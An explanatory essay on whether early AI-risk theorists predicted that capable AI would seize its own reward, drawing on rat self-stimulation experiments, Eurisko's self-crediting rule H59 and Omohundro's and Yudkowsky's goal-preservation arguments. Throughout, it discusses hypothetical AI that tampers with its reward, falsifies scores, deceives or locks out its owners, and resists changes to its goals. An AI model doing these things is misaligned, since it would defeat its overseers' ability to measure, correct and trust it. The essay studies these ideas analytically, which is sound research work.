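# Did early AI-risk writers predict that capable AI systems would seize their own reward?

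## What wireheading is, and what would count as predicting it

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, wireheading means obtaining reward by interfering with whatever measures or delivers it, without achieving what the designers meant to reward. The word comes from 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a lever to send current into their own brains. Many AI systems learn from a numerical reward, and a system that could reach the source of that number might raise it directly instead of doing its task.

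People who write about the dangers of advanced AI often say that the field's early theorists predicted that capable AI systems would seize their own reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, wrote that many people still seemed to expect something similar from very capable trained systems, and argued that they were mistaken. What the early theorists predicted affects how we read the evidence. A capable system that leaves its reward alone counts against them if they made the prediction about all capable machines, but it may have no bearing on what they wrote if they meant only machines of a particular design.

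"Classical" has no settled boundary, but a workable span runs from 1983 to 2014. In 1983 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described the misbehaviour of Eurisko, a program that could rewrite its own rules. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence*, and Yampolskiy surveyed what others had written about wireheading in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*. Steve Omohundro, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcus Hutter, Mark Ring, Laurent Orseau, Daniel Dewey and Bill Hibbard all wrote on the subject between those dates. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of efforts to keep AI from causing an existential catastrophe, dates the start of formal work to the 2000s and concentrates on Yudkowsky and Bostrom. A stricter list based on that history would exclude Lenat, who was reporting on a program rather than warning of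 a danger, and perhaps Hutter, whose subject was a mathematical theory of intelligence. The choice of writers can affect the answer, because Hutter, Ring and Orseau studied agents that maximise reward by definition, whereas Omohundro's examples have goals in the outside world. The closing date is also approximate, since Everitt and Hutter (2016) were still reasoning in the same style in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*.

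### Agents, rewards and utility functions

An agent is a system that takes actions and receives observations in return. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, described an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it, whatever its internal design. A utility function expresses such a goal by assigning a number to each outcome, or to each history of events. An ideal agent takes the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of the action's possible results, each multiplied by its probability.

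A reward signal is a number that a learning system receives after it acts, which its designers intend to reflect how well the system did. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm uses the signal to adjust the system so that behaviour followed by high reward becomes more likely. Training a system with reward does not by itself make reward the system's goal, although many writers have treated the two as equivalent. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, the number the system actually receives. A computer program usually calculates the observed reward from sensor data, and users can sometimes revise the program. An agent could interfere at any of these points.

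Much of the theory concerns AIXI, Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter 2012) states in a single line. At each step, AIXI acts, and its environment returns an observation (a camera image, for example) and a reward. To choose an action, AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its perceptions so far. A program ℓ bits long receives the weight 2^−ℓ, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward from the present step to the last, r_k + … + r_m, averaged over the programs with those weights. No real computer can carry this out. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward across all computable environments under this weighting, although another agent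 may do better in a particular environment.

AIXI's goal is, by definition, its reward signal. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), express the same assumption as a utility function in which the utility of a history is its most recent reward.

### A greenhouse controller with three options

Suppose a controller runs a greenhouse in winter, and the owner wants the air warm. A thermometer measures the temperature on a scale where higher numbers are warmer, and a register in the controller's memory stores the reading as the controller's reward. The controller has three options tonight.

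| Action | Register | Thermometer | True warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the air | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Warm only the thermometer | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Overwrite the register | 100 | 2 | 2 |

If the controller's utility is the number in the register, it overwrites the register, because that gives 100, while warming the thermometer gives 10 and heating the air gives 8. If its utility is the thermometer reading, it warms the thermometer, because overwriting the register would leave the reading at 2. If its utility is the true warmth of the air, it heats the air, because the other two actions would leave the greenhouse at 2. The controller can be equally intelligent and know the same facts about the building in all three cases.

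The controller perceives both the register and the thermometer reading, so a utility function over either is observation-based. A utility function over the true warmth is a world-state utility, which applies to the state of the world as the agent models it and uses the sensors only as evidence. Such an agent can still fail if its model is wrong. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. He regards this as a much simpler kind of failure than wireheading.

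A controller's capability matters because it affects the chance that overwriting the register will work. Suppose a less capable controller cannot reach the thermometer and has a 5 per cent chance of overwriting the register, and everything stays at 2 if it fails. Even if its utility is the number in the register, the attempt is worth only 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 2 = 6.9, so it heats the air instead, which is worth 8. Overwriting becomes the better choice once the chance of success passes about 6 per cent. Below that point, an owner watching the controller could not tell it from one whose utility is true warmth. Good behaviour by weak systems is therefore poor evidence against the prediction that capable ones would seize their reward.

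### Where wireheading stops and reward hacking begins

Warming the thermometer and overwriting the register both count as wireheading in the broad sense. Some writers prefer a narrower sense. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* reserves the word for direct tampering with the reward signal, such as setting the register, and uses a separate name for interference with sensors. The broad sense fits the older literature better, since Yampolskiy treated sensory illusion as an indirect form of wireheading. Hibbard saw a difficulty in applying the word to agents without a reward signal, because the analogy with the rats is exact only for reward learners. He proposed extending it to them using the delusion box, Ring and Orseau's hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations.

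A definition of wireheading also has to settle how far the measuring apparatus extends. In *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong (2019) imagines an AI whose task is to raise air pressure. It wireheads if it rewrites its reward counter, threatens the people who set the reward, takes over the world's barometers, or builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air. Filling the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be terrible, but Armstrong does not count it as wireheading, because it is on the same scale as the task. He defines wireheading as manipulating a "narrow measurement channel" that afterwards fails to measure the goal. He concedes that the boundary is unclear, since the domes could grow until they merge into one that covers the planet.

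Reward hacking is a wider category than wireheading. A system hacks its reward when it scores well on a flawed measure of success in a way its designers did not intend, whether or not it interferes with the measuring device. Suppose the greenhouse owner chose warmth as a stand-in for healthy tomatoes, and the controller heats the air until the plants die. The thermometer and the register are both accurate, but the owner picked a bad measure. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, class wireheading as a subset of reward hacking and point out that the remedies differ. Designers can replace a bad measure with a better one, but to prevent wireheading they need a system that cannot control its own reward signal.

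The two can be hard to tell apart. For example, a well-known boat-racing agent kept circling through the same targets to raise its score and never finished the course. Armstrong thinks this was probably not wireheading, because the designers intended the agent to hit targets, though he would be more willing to call it that in a much richer game. Such examples are relevant to the claim about early AI-risk theory only if the system interfered with the measurement itself.

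### Four predictions that share a name

Yampolskiy's survey lists many ways a capable machine might wirehead. Four of them recur in later arguments, where writers often treat them as one.

In the mildest version, the machine rewrites its reward and goes idle. Yampolskiy reports a belief that any system able to understand and change itself would lose all drive to do useful work, because it could give itself "counterfeit utility", Omohundro's term for a high score on a measure of success when nothing has been achieved. In the greenhouse example, the register would read 100 while the heater stayed off, and the owner would lose some tomatoes. On this view, wireheading is mainly a reason not to invest in such machines.

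In a darker prediction, the machine seizes its reward and then defends it against people. Yampolskiy, citing Yudkowsky, describes a system that subdues or kills everyone to remove whatever might reduce its reward. This machine differs from the idle one in how far ahead it counts. Suppose the controller adds up the register over the next thousand nights, and each day there is a 1 per cent chance that the owner notices the trick and permanently restores the old arrangement, at 8 a night. If the controller does nothing about the owner, the trick lasts about a hundred nights on average, and the expected total is roughly 17,200. If it locks the owner out from the start, the total is 100,000.

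A machine can also fool its own sensors. In Yampolskiy's version, it builds a virtual world in which its task is complete and places itself inside. The reward machinery still works exactly as designed, but on false inputs. A controller that maximises the thermometer reading behaves this way, and it never touches the reward register.

Lastly, a machine might swap its goal for an easier one, such as rewarding itself for something that would have happened anyway. The greenhouse controller could replace "keep the air warm" with "keep the door where it is". Whether an agent would make the swap depends on which goal it uses to evaluate the change. The result is worth 2 if the controller judges it by the old goal of warmth, but gets a perfect score if it uses the new goal.

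A writer can accept one of these and doubt another. Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, rewarded partly for its battery level and the condition of its body and partly by human teachers. He answered "Likely no" to whether it would take drugs, meaning hack its reward system, because the robot would die and its long-term reward would be small. In the same list, under manipulation, he wrote "Manipulate or threaten teacher to give more reward", with no such denial. He also warned that many of the answers probably depend on the robot's upbringing. Readers could therefore take Hutter for a sceptic about reward seizure or for someone who predicted it, depending on which remark they saw quoted.

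### Conditional predictions and trained systems

A conditional prediction applies only to agents of a stated design. Omohundro gives a clear example in his talk, a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot is told to make the register as large as possible, it could discover that it can increase the count without playing. It does not have that problem if its utility function is instead defined over what its makers want to happen in the world. Asked whether AI systems in general will wirehead, Omohundro replies that "it depends very critically on exactly how you formulate your utility function".

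Omohundro (2008) made a bolder forecast about behaviour other than wireheading. He argued in *The basic AI drives* that sufficiently advanced systems "of any design" would have certain drives, such as a drive to improve themselves, "unless explicitly counteracted". This is a prediction about default behaviour, and it is close to unconditional. To show that early theory predicted reward seizure, we would need an equally strong statement about wireheading, or one writer saying both that agents of some design will seize their reward and that builders will produce agents of that design. Everitt and Hutter say the first when they write that reinforcement-learning agents have an incentive to take a shortcut through the reward sensor. But they offer this as a reason to build a different kind of agent, so it is hardly a forecast of what future AI will do.

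The most common condition on the prediction is that the agent is a reward learner. *Superintelligence and wireheading* describes a common impression that such an agent might be keen to control its reward channel, while an agent with a utility function over states of the world would not. The essay then questions whether the second kind of agent is exempt, because one part of it might become far more capable than the rest.

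"Reward learner" is ambiguous. In a footnote, Everitt and colleagues call any agent that optimises a reward signal a reinforcement-learning agent, so such an agent pursues reward by definition. Engineers commonly use the same phrase for any system produced by reinforcement learning, which leaves open what the system pursues. Ring and Orseau move from one kind of agent to the other within a few lines. Their arguments concern idealised agents with exact utility functions, but they introduce the delusion box as a model of a "(likely) event" in the real world, where an intelligent agent finds a short-circuit to high utility.

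The greenhouse table shows why the step needs its own argument. Suppose that throughout its training the controller only ever heats the air. The register, the thermometer and the true warmth are then all at 8 every time, so the controller gets the same rewards whichever of the three it is learning to pursue. Turner makes the general point that a process that selects for reward selects equally for whatever accompanies reward in training. He argues that training will mostly strengthen the computations that were active when reward arrived, and that these usually concern the task. He accepts that AIXI would kill its makers and wirehead forever, but denies that real systems become more like AIXI as training makes them more intelligent.

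This argument has limits, some of which Turner states himself. It covers one family of training methods, in which the algorithm adjusts a system's behaviour directly and the system does not plan with a learned model of the world. He had not analysed what happens when training starts from a language model, which already contains a lot of text about rewards. He also agrees that if a system stumbles on the reward button early in training, pressing it could become a habit, so he advises keeping the button out of reach until the system can foresee the effects of pressing it. Everitt and colleagues see no reason in principle why an advanced learning system could not find such an exploit, since people can plainly see how it would bring more reward. They too are writing about a system "designed to maximize reward".

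## Rats, addicts and Eurisko: the cases early writers reasoned from

The first writers to ask whether a machine would seize its own reward had no capable machine to observe, so they reasoned from rats with electrodes in their brains, people who take drugs or forge money, and Eurisko, the self-modifying program that Lenat built at Stanford.

### The rats and the lever

Around 1953 the psychologist James Olds put a rat in an open box, with a wire running from its brain to an electric stimulator, and pressed a switch whenever the rat entered one corner. Olds recalls in *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* that the rat wandered off after the first half-second pulse and came back, returned sooner after the second, and stayed where it was after the third. He could soon steer it to any corner an observer chose.

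Olds and his colleague Peter Milner then let rats switch on the current themselves by pressing a lever. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported on 15 rats with electrodes in different parts of the brain. According to SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, four rats with electrodes in the septal area, in the forebrain, spent 75 to 92 per cent of the time responding when the lever worked, and 6 to 21 per cent when the experimenters had turned the current off. The notes also describe two rats with electrodes in one part of the midbrain that did not respond at all while the current was on, which suggests that they disliked it.

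The very high response rates in popular accounts come from later work. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, found that once rats had got used to the box, they pressed a lever that gave no stimulation about five times an hour or less. When the lever stimulated the most effective part of the midbrain, they pressed it up to 7,000 times an hour, but at the front of the forebrain the figure was only about 200. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. The appetite for stimulation was insatiable only at some sites, though Yampolskiy's survey describes it as apparently insatiable in general. A rat with a septal electrode pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it had the lever for one hour or all 24.

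According to SimpleStudy, the rats of 1954 ate normally outside the box, and the experimenters killed them afterwards to examine their brains. People often say, wrongly, that the rats starved to death. Yampolskiy similarly writes that self-stimulation displaced all interest in food and water and eventually led to premature death.

Later experiments give the claim more support. *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* describes one in which rats had access to food for 45 minutes a day, just long enough to eat what they needed to stay healthy. When they could also stimulate their brains during those 45 minutes, they almost stopped eating. Olds writes that they would have died "but for the benign intervention of the experimenter".

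Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, tested how general the effect was. They kept 16 rats without water for 23½ hours a day, then gave each rat half an hour in a box with one lever for water and another for brain stimulation. Later they repeated the test with food instead of water. Eight rats almost entirely neglected both food and water over the four days of each test, while the other eight kept working for both. Seven of the eight self-depriving rats had the electrode in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres central to reward, and none of the other group did.

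Rossi and Stutz also checked whether the current took away the rats' hunger. They recorded each rat's pattern of self-stimulation, then played it back while only the food or water lever was working. The rats received the same pulses without pressing for them, and kept working for food and water as before. The self-depriving rats evidently still wanted to eat, but preferred the current when they had to choose.

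These experiments support a narrower claim than the popular one. When rats had to choose between food and current during the same short part of the day, some would have starved if the experimenters had let them, depending on where the electrode was.

The idea of wireheading goes back to these experiments, but the word "wirehead" comes from science fiction. Larry Niven used it in his stories for people who run an electric current into the pleasure centres of their own brains. In *Death by Ecstasy* (1969), one such man starves to death with the wire in his head.

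### Addicts and counterfeiters

In *The Wirehead Problem*, a talk about machine intelligence, Tyler describes drug addicts as people who have turned themselves into wireheads by stimulating their pleasure centres with chemicals. He also uses them to show that a wirehead need not be harmless or idle. A heroin addict still needs money for the next dose, and may turn to crime to get it. A machine that had seized its reward might likewise have to work, or fight, to keep it.

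Counterfeit money is the other common example. Yampolskiy, drawing on Omohundro, points out that money is supposed to measure the value of goods and services, and that a counterfeiter produces the measure without producing anything of value. He extends the comparison to students who hack into school computers to change their grades and to companies that pay for favourable reviews.

The analogies to addiction and counterfeiting support different conclusions about machines. An addict interferes with his own reward system, while a counterfeiter corrupts a measure that other people rely on, so that he can get the things money buys. A machine could likewise corrupt the score its owners judge it by, even if it didn't care about the score itself, because a good score would keep them from interfering with its other plans. To conclude from counterfeiting that a machine would overwrite its own reward,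 we would also have to assume that it values the number for its own sake.

Tyler notes that most people earn an honest living and that some refuse pleasure-inducing drugs, though he partly credits policing with keeping wireheads in a minority. Yampolskiy observes that people normally have no direct access to the workings of their own brains. We therefore don't know how many would resist the temptation if they could adjust their brains as easily as a program can change a number in memory.

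### A program that could rewrite its own rules

Eurisko was the only machine among the early cases. Yampolskiy, writing three decades later, took both of his historical examples of machine wireheading from it. The program looked for new ideas in areas such as number theory, circuit design and the war game Traveller by applying heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding and judging ideas. Lenat stored the heuristics in the same form as the ideas they worked on, so one heuristic could modify another or create a new one.

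Each item in the program had a number called its Worth, between 0 and 1,000, which changed with experience. The energy gun, one of the weapons in Traveller, began with a Worth of 500, which fell to 100 after many simulated battles had shown that armour could stop it. The scoring worked well enough that fleets designed with Eurisko won the national Traveller tournament in 1981 and 1982, although Lenat had never played the game before the first tournament. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the win and the program about 40 per cent, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984).

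The scoring could also go badly wrong. Lenat (1983) reports in *EURISKO* that one of the first heuristics the program created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. He and his colleagues were excited but could not see what made it so good. After monitoring it carefully, they found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a new conjecture of high worth.

This worked because H59 added its name only to ideas that had already scored well, so it shared the credit for successes without being responsible for any failures. A heuristic that actually proposes ideas produces many failures. In Lenat's circuit-design work, only about one plausible candidate in 500 turned out to be interesting.

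Yampolskiy quotes Lenat on a different failure. Lenat recalls leaving Eurisko to run overnight and often finding it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its own rules so that "making no errors at all" counted for as much as making productive discoveries. Eurisko could avoid errors by doing nothing, so it did nothing until Lenat came in.

In the oddest case, during what Lenat calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", Eurisko produced a heuristic that rated every machine-made heuristic as terrible and marked it for deletion. That heuristic was itself machine-made, and Eurisko happened to delete it among the first, which ended the problem.

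Lenat found it particularly hard to stop rules from exploiting the scoring as H59 had. The rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he wrote there. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

H59 comes closest to wireheading, since it falsified the records its score depended on. But this benefited only that one rule, and it made Eurisko as a whole worse at telling good rules from bad ones. The idle nights look more like a program replacing a hard goal with an easy one, but by Lenat's account Eurisko changed its values before it found that inactivity satisfied them. The episode is therefore poor evidence that a machine will pick a new goal because it is easy. The heuristic that deleted itself was not wireheading, because it obtained no reward.

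### What later writers took from Eurisko

Johnson wrote for a general audience in 1984 that Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic, H59, "had learned how to cheat". Omohundro called it a "parasite" rule in a 2008 passage that Yampolskiy also quotes. That is closer to what happened, because H59 had no concept of honest credit to violate. The program's search produced it by chance, and it survived because the scoring favoured it.

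Omohundro used the story to show that the failure is possible, while arguing that advanced systems would try to prevent it. Yampolskiy drew a more worrying lesson. He called the Eurisko examples "mostly interesting as proofs of concept", but he expected future systems to be both self-modifying and superintelligent, which would make the security of their reward functions critically important. Both writers could cite the same rule because it shows only that a program able to alter its own scoring records may come to do so.

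Eurisko may also have failed because it wasn't intelligent enough to foresee the consequences of its changes, and a good deal in Lenat's paper supports this explanation. Eurisko generally tested a change by making it. It once loosened a heuristic called H12 by replacing an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The new version was flagged as relevant much more often but never actually was relevant. Eurisko then deleted it and wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. Lenat adds that the program's attempts to modify its own control code always resulted in bugs. A program that could predict a rule's effects before adopting it would have detected that H59 contributed nothing. If this explanation is right, greater intelligence might fix the problem.

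But the same improvement could undo Lenat's remedy. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) lists wireheading among the problems of self-improving AI and rejects any safeguard that relies on the AI having limited intelligence. He argues that such safeguards might work very well for a while but would fail utterly in the long term. Yampolskiy cites Yudkowsky when he discusses Lenat's protected code. He thinks that hiding or hardwiring the reward function would probably work for systems below human level, but that a superintelligent system might break the protection, get a third party to break it, or put pressure on its designers. Tyler also regards walling off the utility function as "destined to fail". None of them had an example of a machine getting past such protection, and Eurisko does not provide one.

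### Why the cases could not settle the question

Experimenters implanted the electrodes and supplied the lever, and the rats worked for the current only after they had felt it. The experiments are therefore evidence about a learner that has a reward button within reach and has already tried it. They don't show whether an animal that had never felt the current would make any effort to get it, which is the more relevant question for a machine whose designers have kept the button out of reach.

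Greater capability could make an agent more or less likely to seize its reward. A more capable agent would be better at reaching the reward, but also at predicting what would happen afterwards. A rat that understood it would starve might leave the lever alone, or it might arrange for someone to feed it while it pressed. Its choice would depend on what it cared about, which the response rates do not measure.

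Eurisko doesn't settle the question either. A cleverer version might have recognised H59 as useless and deleted it, or found a way into the protected code and raised its own scores. The actual program could do neither reliably, so its behaviour is compatible with both expectations. Tyler acknowledged that "relatively little experimental evidence" bore directly on the problem. To predict what a far more capable machine would do, writers had to argue from what it would value and how it would judge a proposed change to its own goals.

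## The argument that rational agents would refuse to wirehead

Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions and the parts of themselves that measure utility. He expected them to treat counterfeit utility as a threat to their goals and guard against it, much as governments set up agencies to catch counterfeiters. If he was right, wireheading should become less likely as machines become more capable, which is the opposite of the prediction people now often attribute to the early theorists.

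### The chess machine and its counter

His example is a chess machine whose utility function is the total number of games it will win. The machine's model of the world includes a model of itself, and it keeps a count of its wins in memory. It could add to the count without playing, which would be equivalent to the rat pressing its lever.

Before the machine changes its own program, it predicts the result. Suppose it has 1,000 days left and normally wins six games a day. If it leaves its program alone, it expects 6,000 wins. If it adds a routine that does nothing but raise the counter, it expects a count in the billions but no wins, because it would spend all its time counting. Its utility function depends on games won, so it rejects the routine. Omohundro concluded that the machine would also work hard to prevent any such change.

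Let U be the machine's present utility function and U′ the one that the altered machine would act on. The present machine chooses using U, so it makes the change only if E[U | change] is greater than E[U | no change], where E is the expected value. Anyone who expects the huge count to lead the machine to make the change is instead using E[U′ | change], which is how well the altered machine would do by its own standard.

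In a 2007 talk, Omohundro compared the choice of whether to wirehead to deciding whether to try crack for the first time. You can imagine being an addict in total bliss, but you decide whether to take the drug based on your present values, and by those values the addict's life might be terrible.

The claim that the machine would work hard against the change needs a little more support. If a routine added a million to the counter in one second and then went back to chess, the machine would lose almost no games. It would have no reason to adopt the routine, but it would have a reason to resist only if it used the count for something, such as choosing openings, because a false count would then make it lose games. The argument also doesn't rule out deceiving people. A machine that wants to win games might still falsify the count if its owners would otherwise unplug it.

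Omohundro thought this reasoning would come to apply to almost every sufficiently powerful system, including systems whose designers never wrote down a utility function. He relied on the expected utility theorem, which grew out of work by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. According to the theorem, an agent that does not act as if it were maximising some expected utility can lose resources without gaining anything. For example, an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley could drive in circles indefinitely, burning petrol. Omohundro expected that a system able to examine itself would find and remove such weaknesses. He also expected it to write its goals down explicitly, so that later versions of itself would keep them.

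### Yudkowsky and the "wirehead fallacy"

Yudkowsky, one of the writers most closely associated with AI risk, had made the essential argument seven years earlier, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He was answering people who thought that a reliably benevolent AI was impossible because any superintelligence would maximise its own pleasure. In a subtler version of their objection, the code that registers a goal as achieved becomes more important to the system than the goal. Yudkowsky called this "the wirehead fallacy" and thought it was a mistake to expect every superintelligence to wirehead.

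One of his reasons was that people have an automatic pleasure system that reacts when they succeed, but an AI could notice its success in the course of ordinary thinking. He also argued that the objection led to a regress. If a mind inevitably confused success with a counter that indicates success, it should go on to confuse the counter with its beliefs about the counter, and so on with no obvious place to stop.

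The regress is a good reply to the claim that every mind must shift from pursuing its goal to pursuing the indicator of that goal. It does not apply to a mind whose goal is the indicator from the start. Designers could build a machine to maximise the number in a register, and that machine would have no reason to switch to maximising its beliefs about the register.

Yudkowsky's last reason is the one Omohundro later developed. An AI that pictures a future in which its goal system has broken down and it has enormous amounts of pleasure thinks "Uh oh", not "Oh boy!", because it judges that future by the goals it has now rather than the goals it would have then. Yudkowsky's argument requires the AI to regard its goal system as a means of achieving its goals, in which case it will recognise a short-circuit as a design flaw.

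Yudkowsky argued that a goal system can protect itself without circular reasoning, because the content of a goal is distinct from its physical representation. An AI can protect the memory that stores its goal simply because losing that memory would make the goal harder to achieve. Similarly, someone can refuse a lobotomy because he values his intelligence, even though his frontal lobes take part in the decision. It would be circular, however, for a man to say he cares about hamburgers because he would otherwise have fewer hamburgers.

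Yudkowsky applied the argument to Eurisko, attributing its self-crediting rule to the program's inability to predict what its changes would do. Suppose an AI is working on an intermediate step because it estimates a 90 per cent chance that the step will lead to its final goal. If it raised the stored figure to 100 per cent, it would devote more time and resources to the step, leaving less for everything else the final goal requires. An AI with enough foresight to notice this would leave the figure alone. He argued that an intermediate goal cannot raise its own priority, because a single decision process chooses every action and measures it by the final goals.

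This describes one kind of architecture, and Eurisko did not have it, since its rules could alter the records that determined their own scores. Omohundro was less confident that a mind would be so unified. *The basic AI drives* says that a system would want its components to pursue utility without counterfeiting it, and might need something like an internal police force or immune system that stayed free of corruption. It adds that it was not yet clear which protective mechanisms AI systems would use. A system might therefore refuse to wirehead as a whole while some of its parts counterfeited utility.

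Yudkowsky proposed banning an AI that cannot yet predict the results of changing itself from making any change that refers explicitly to its goal system. The AI would obey the ban because its programmers had told it that such changes would probably do harm, whereas Lenat had locked Eurisko out of its protected code. The ban would relax as the AI's predictions improved. There would be a dangerous period if the AI learned to alter its goal system before it could reliably foresee the results. Tomasik (2014) similarly suggested that agents may avoid wireheading either because they are too dumb to know how or because they are smart enough to realise that it would defeat their current values, though he called the argument speculative.

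### Gandhi's pill and the Gödel machine

In Yudkowsky's best-known illustration, which dates from 2011 and which Yampolskiy quotes, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he does not now want to kill people and knows that he would be more likely to do so if he wanted to. Yudkowsky takes the example to support a "folk theorem" (a result that people in a field accept without a full published proof) that rational agents under ordinary circumstances will change themselves only in ways that preserve their utility functions.

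The pill would change what Gandhi wants, whereas wireheading can leave an agent's goals unchanged. A closer comparison would be a pill that convinced Gandhi he had brought peace to the world while the violence continued. He would refuse this pill too if his goal were peace, but he would take it if his goal were to feel that there is peace. Taking it would not violate the folk theorem, because his goal would stay the same.

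The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a self-improving program, called a Gödel machine, around a similar principle. The program can rewrite its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite would be useful. Yampolskiy quotes Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011) as saying that it may rewrite its utility function only if it can first prove that the current utility function favours the rewrite. Unlike Gandhi, who has to predict correctly what the pill will do, a Gödel machine leaves its utility function unchanged if it cannot find a proof.

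Requiring a proof guards against careless changes, but a proof is only as reliable as the program's assumptions about the world. The requirement also doesn't protect a register that the utility function reads. If the current utility function is the number in the register, the machine may be able to prove that overwriting the register is useful, and it can then do so without changing its utility function.

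The argument implies that a rational agent would protect a bad goal as firmly as a good one. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. If the robot were a wirehead, with the goal of raising the register, it would likewise resist an owner who tried to make it care about winning games, because that would leave the register lower.

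Yampolskiy cites Yudkowsky's 2011 work both for Gandhi's refusal and for the machine that kills everyone to secure its reward channel. Yudkowsky could consistently hold both views because the machine's goal is its reward, and it gives up nothing it values when it seizes the channel.

### When a rational agent would change its goals

Omohundro described three situations in which a system might want to change its utility function. In each, it matters to the system that its utility function physically exists somewhere.

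In the oddest of Omohundro's cases, the utility function refers to itself. He imagines a system whose utility is the total time during which its stored utility function is the constant zero. To get any utility, the system must replace its utility function with zero. It then has no motive to do anything, including change back. He thought designers were unlikely to build such a system, because they want to influence what a system does in the world and not just what it stores in memory.

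A system might also delete part of its utility function to save space, if the function took up a large share of its memory and that part seemed very unlikely to matter. This would be risky, because circumstances might change and make the deleted part important. Omohundro expected most utility functions to be too small for the saving to be worth it.

The third situation, which he credits to Carl Shulman, involves threats. An agent's enemies may not believe it would retaliate after an attack if retaliating would make it worse off. The agent could then add a desire for revenge to its utility function and show them the change. If this convinces them not to attack, the agent is better off by its original utility function. However, it is difficult to prove to an enemy that the change is real.

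In 2013 Omohundro added cases in which a system under pressure might accept changes to its goals. A system that had become very poor might accept payment to promote a marketer's products as one of its goals. A system defeated in war might agree to changes that kept some of its original goals, since the alternative was destruction, and a criminal system might accept law-abiding goals to stay out of prison. If the chess machine expects its owners to destroy it tonight, a new goal that leaves it playing chess one day a week is better by its present standard, because otherwise it expects to win no more games.

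These cases show that an agent that judges changes by its current goals will not always keep those goals. They are exceptions to the folk theorem but follow from the same calculation, since the agent makes the change only when its present utility function favours it. They are also not wireheading, because even the system that sets its utility function to zero obtains exactly what that function originally counted.

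### Yampolskiy's objections

Yampolskiy presented the refusal argument at length but concluded that wireheading was still an unsolved problem for self-improving machines above a certain capacity. His main objection was that no real agent can predict the effects of a change perfectly. An agent that evaluated changes to its reward function correctly 99 per cent of the time would do far better than any human, but one decision in every hundred would still be wrong and lead to an unsafe change. Since a superintelligent machine would make trillions of decisions per second, he argued, it would go astray as soon as someone turned it on.

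The calculation treats every decision as one about the reward function, but nearly all of a machine's trillions of decisions would concern other things, such as which chess move to examine next. It also assumes that every mistake is an unsafe change, but a machine that wrongly rejects a harmless change keeps its old goals and loses only a possible improvement. A machine that rejected every change to its reward function would never make an unsafe one, however poor its judgement.

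Part of the objection survives, because a self-improving machine cannot reject every change, and changes to other parts of its program might damage its goals by accident. If each accepted change has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that its goals are intact falls to about a half after 69 changes and below 1 per cent after 500. To have a 99 per cent chance of surviving a million changes, it would need an error rate of about one in 100 million per change. However, this is an argument that goals will drift, and they could drift in any direction. A damaged chess machine might come to prefer checkers or try to lose, and there is no reason to expect it to want its counter to go up.

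Yampolskiy also thinks that the Gandhi example makes the choice too easy, because Gandhi knows exactly what the pill does. A real agent that found a pill would not know this, and working out all its effects would be nearly impossible. If the pill offers no benefit, the agent can leave it alone, as Yudkowsky's ban would require. The harder case is a change with a known benefit and a possible hidden harm. Suppose a new search program would raise the chess machine's expected wins from 6,000 to 7,200, but has a chance p of scrambling its goals so that it never wins again. The machine should accept if 7,200 × (1 − p) is more than 6,000, which is true for any p below one in six. A perfectly rational machine might therefore knowingly take a 15 per cent risk of losing its goals. This refutes the claim that such agents always keep their goals, but the machine is still taking the risk to win more games.

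He adds that the value of a change depends on how far ahead the agent looks. People tend to discount the future hyperbolically, giving extra weight to whatever is immediately available. Someone might intend to refuse a drug next month and then take it when the time comes. Judging a change by its current goals does little to protect such an agent, because its preferences shift as the drug gets closer. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to remove irrationalities of this kind, but the objection applies to any system that has not yet done so.

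In a more philosophical objection, Yampolskiy suggests that an agent that fully understood its own design might realise that it has a "meta-goal" of fulfilling goals in general. It could then switch to goals that are easier to fulfil. But the chess machine's utility function counts games won, so a future in which it easily achieves some other goal instead scores zero. It would be willing to switch only if its utility function already valued fulfilling whatever goals it happened to have. Someone could build such a machine, perhaps by accident, but the chess machine would not become one by understanding its own design.

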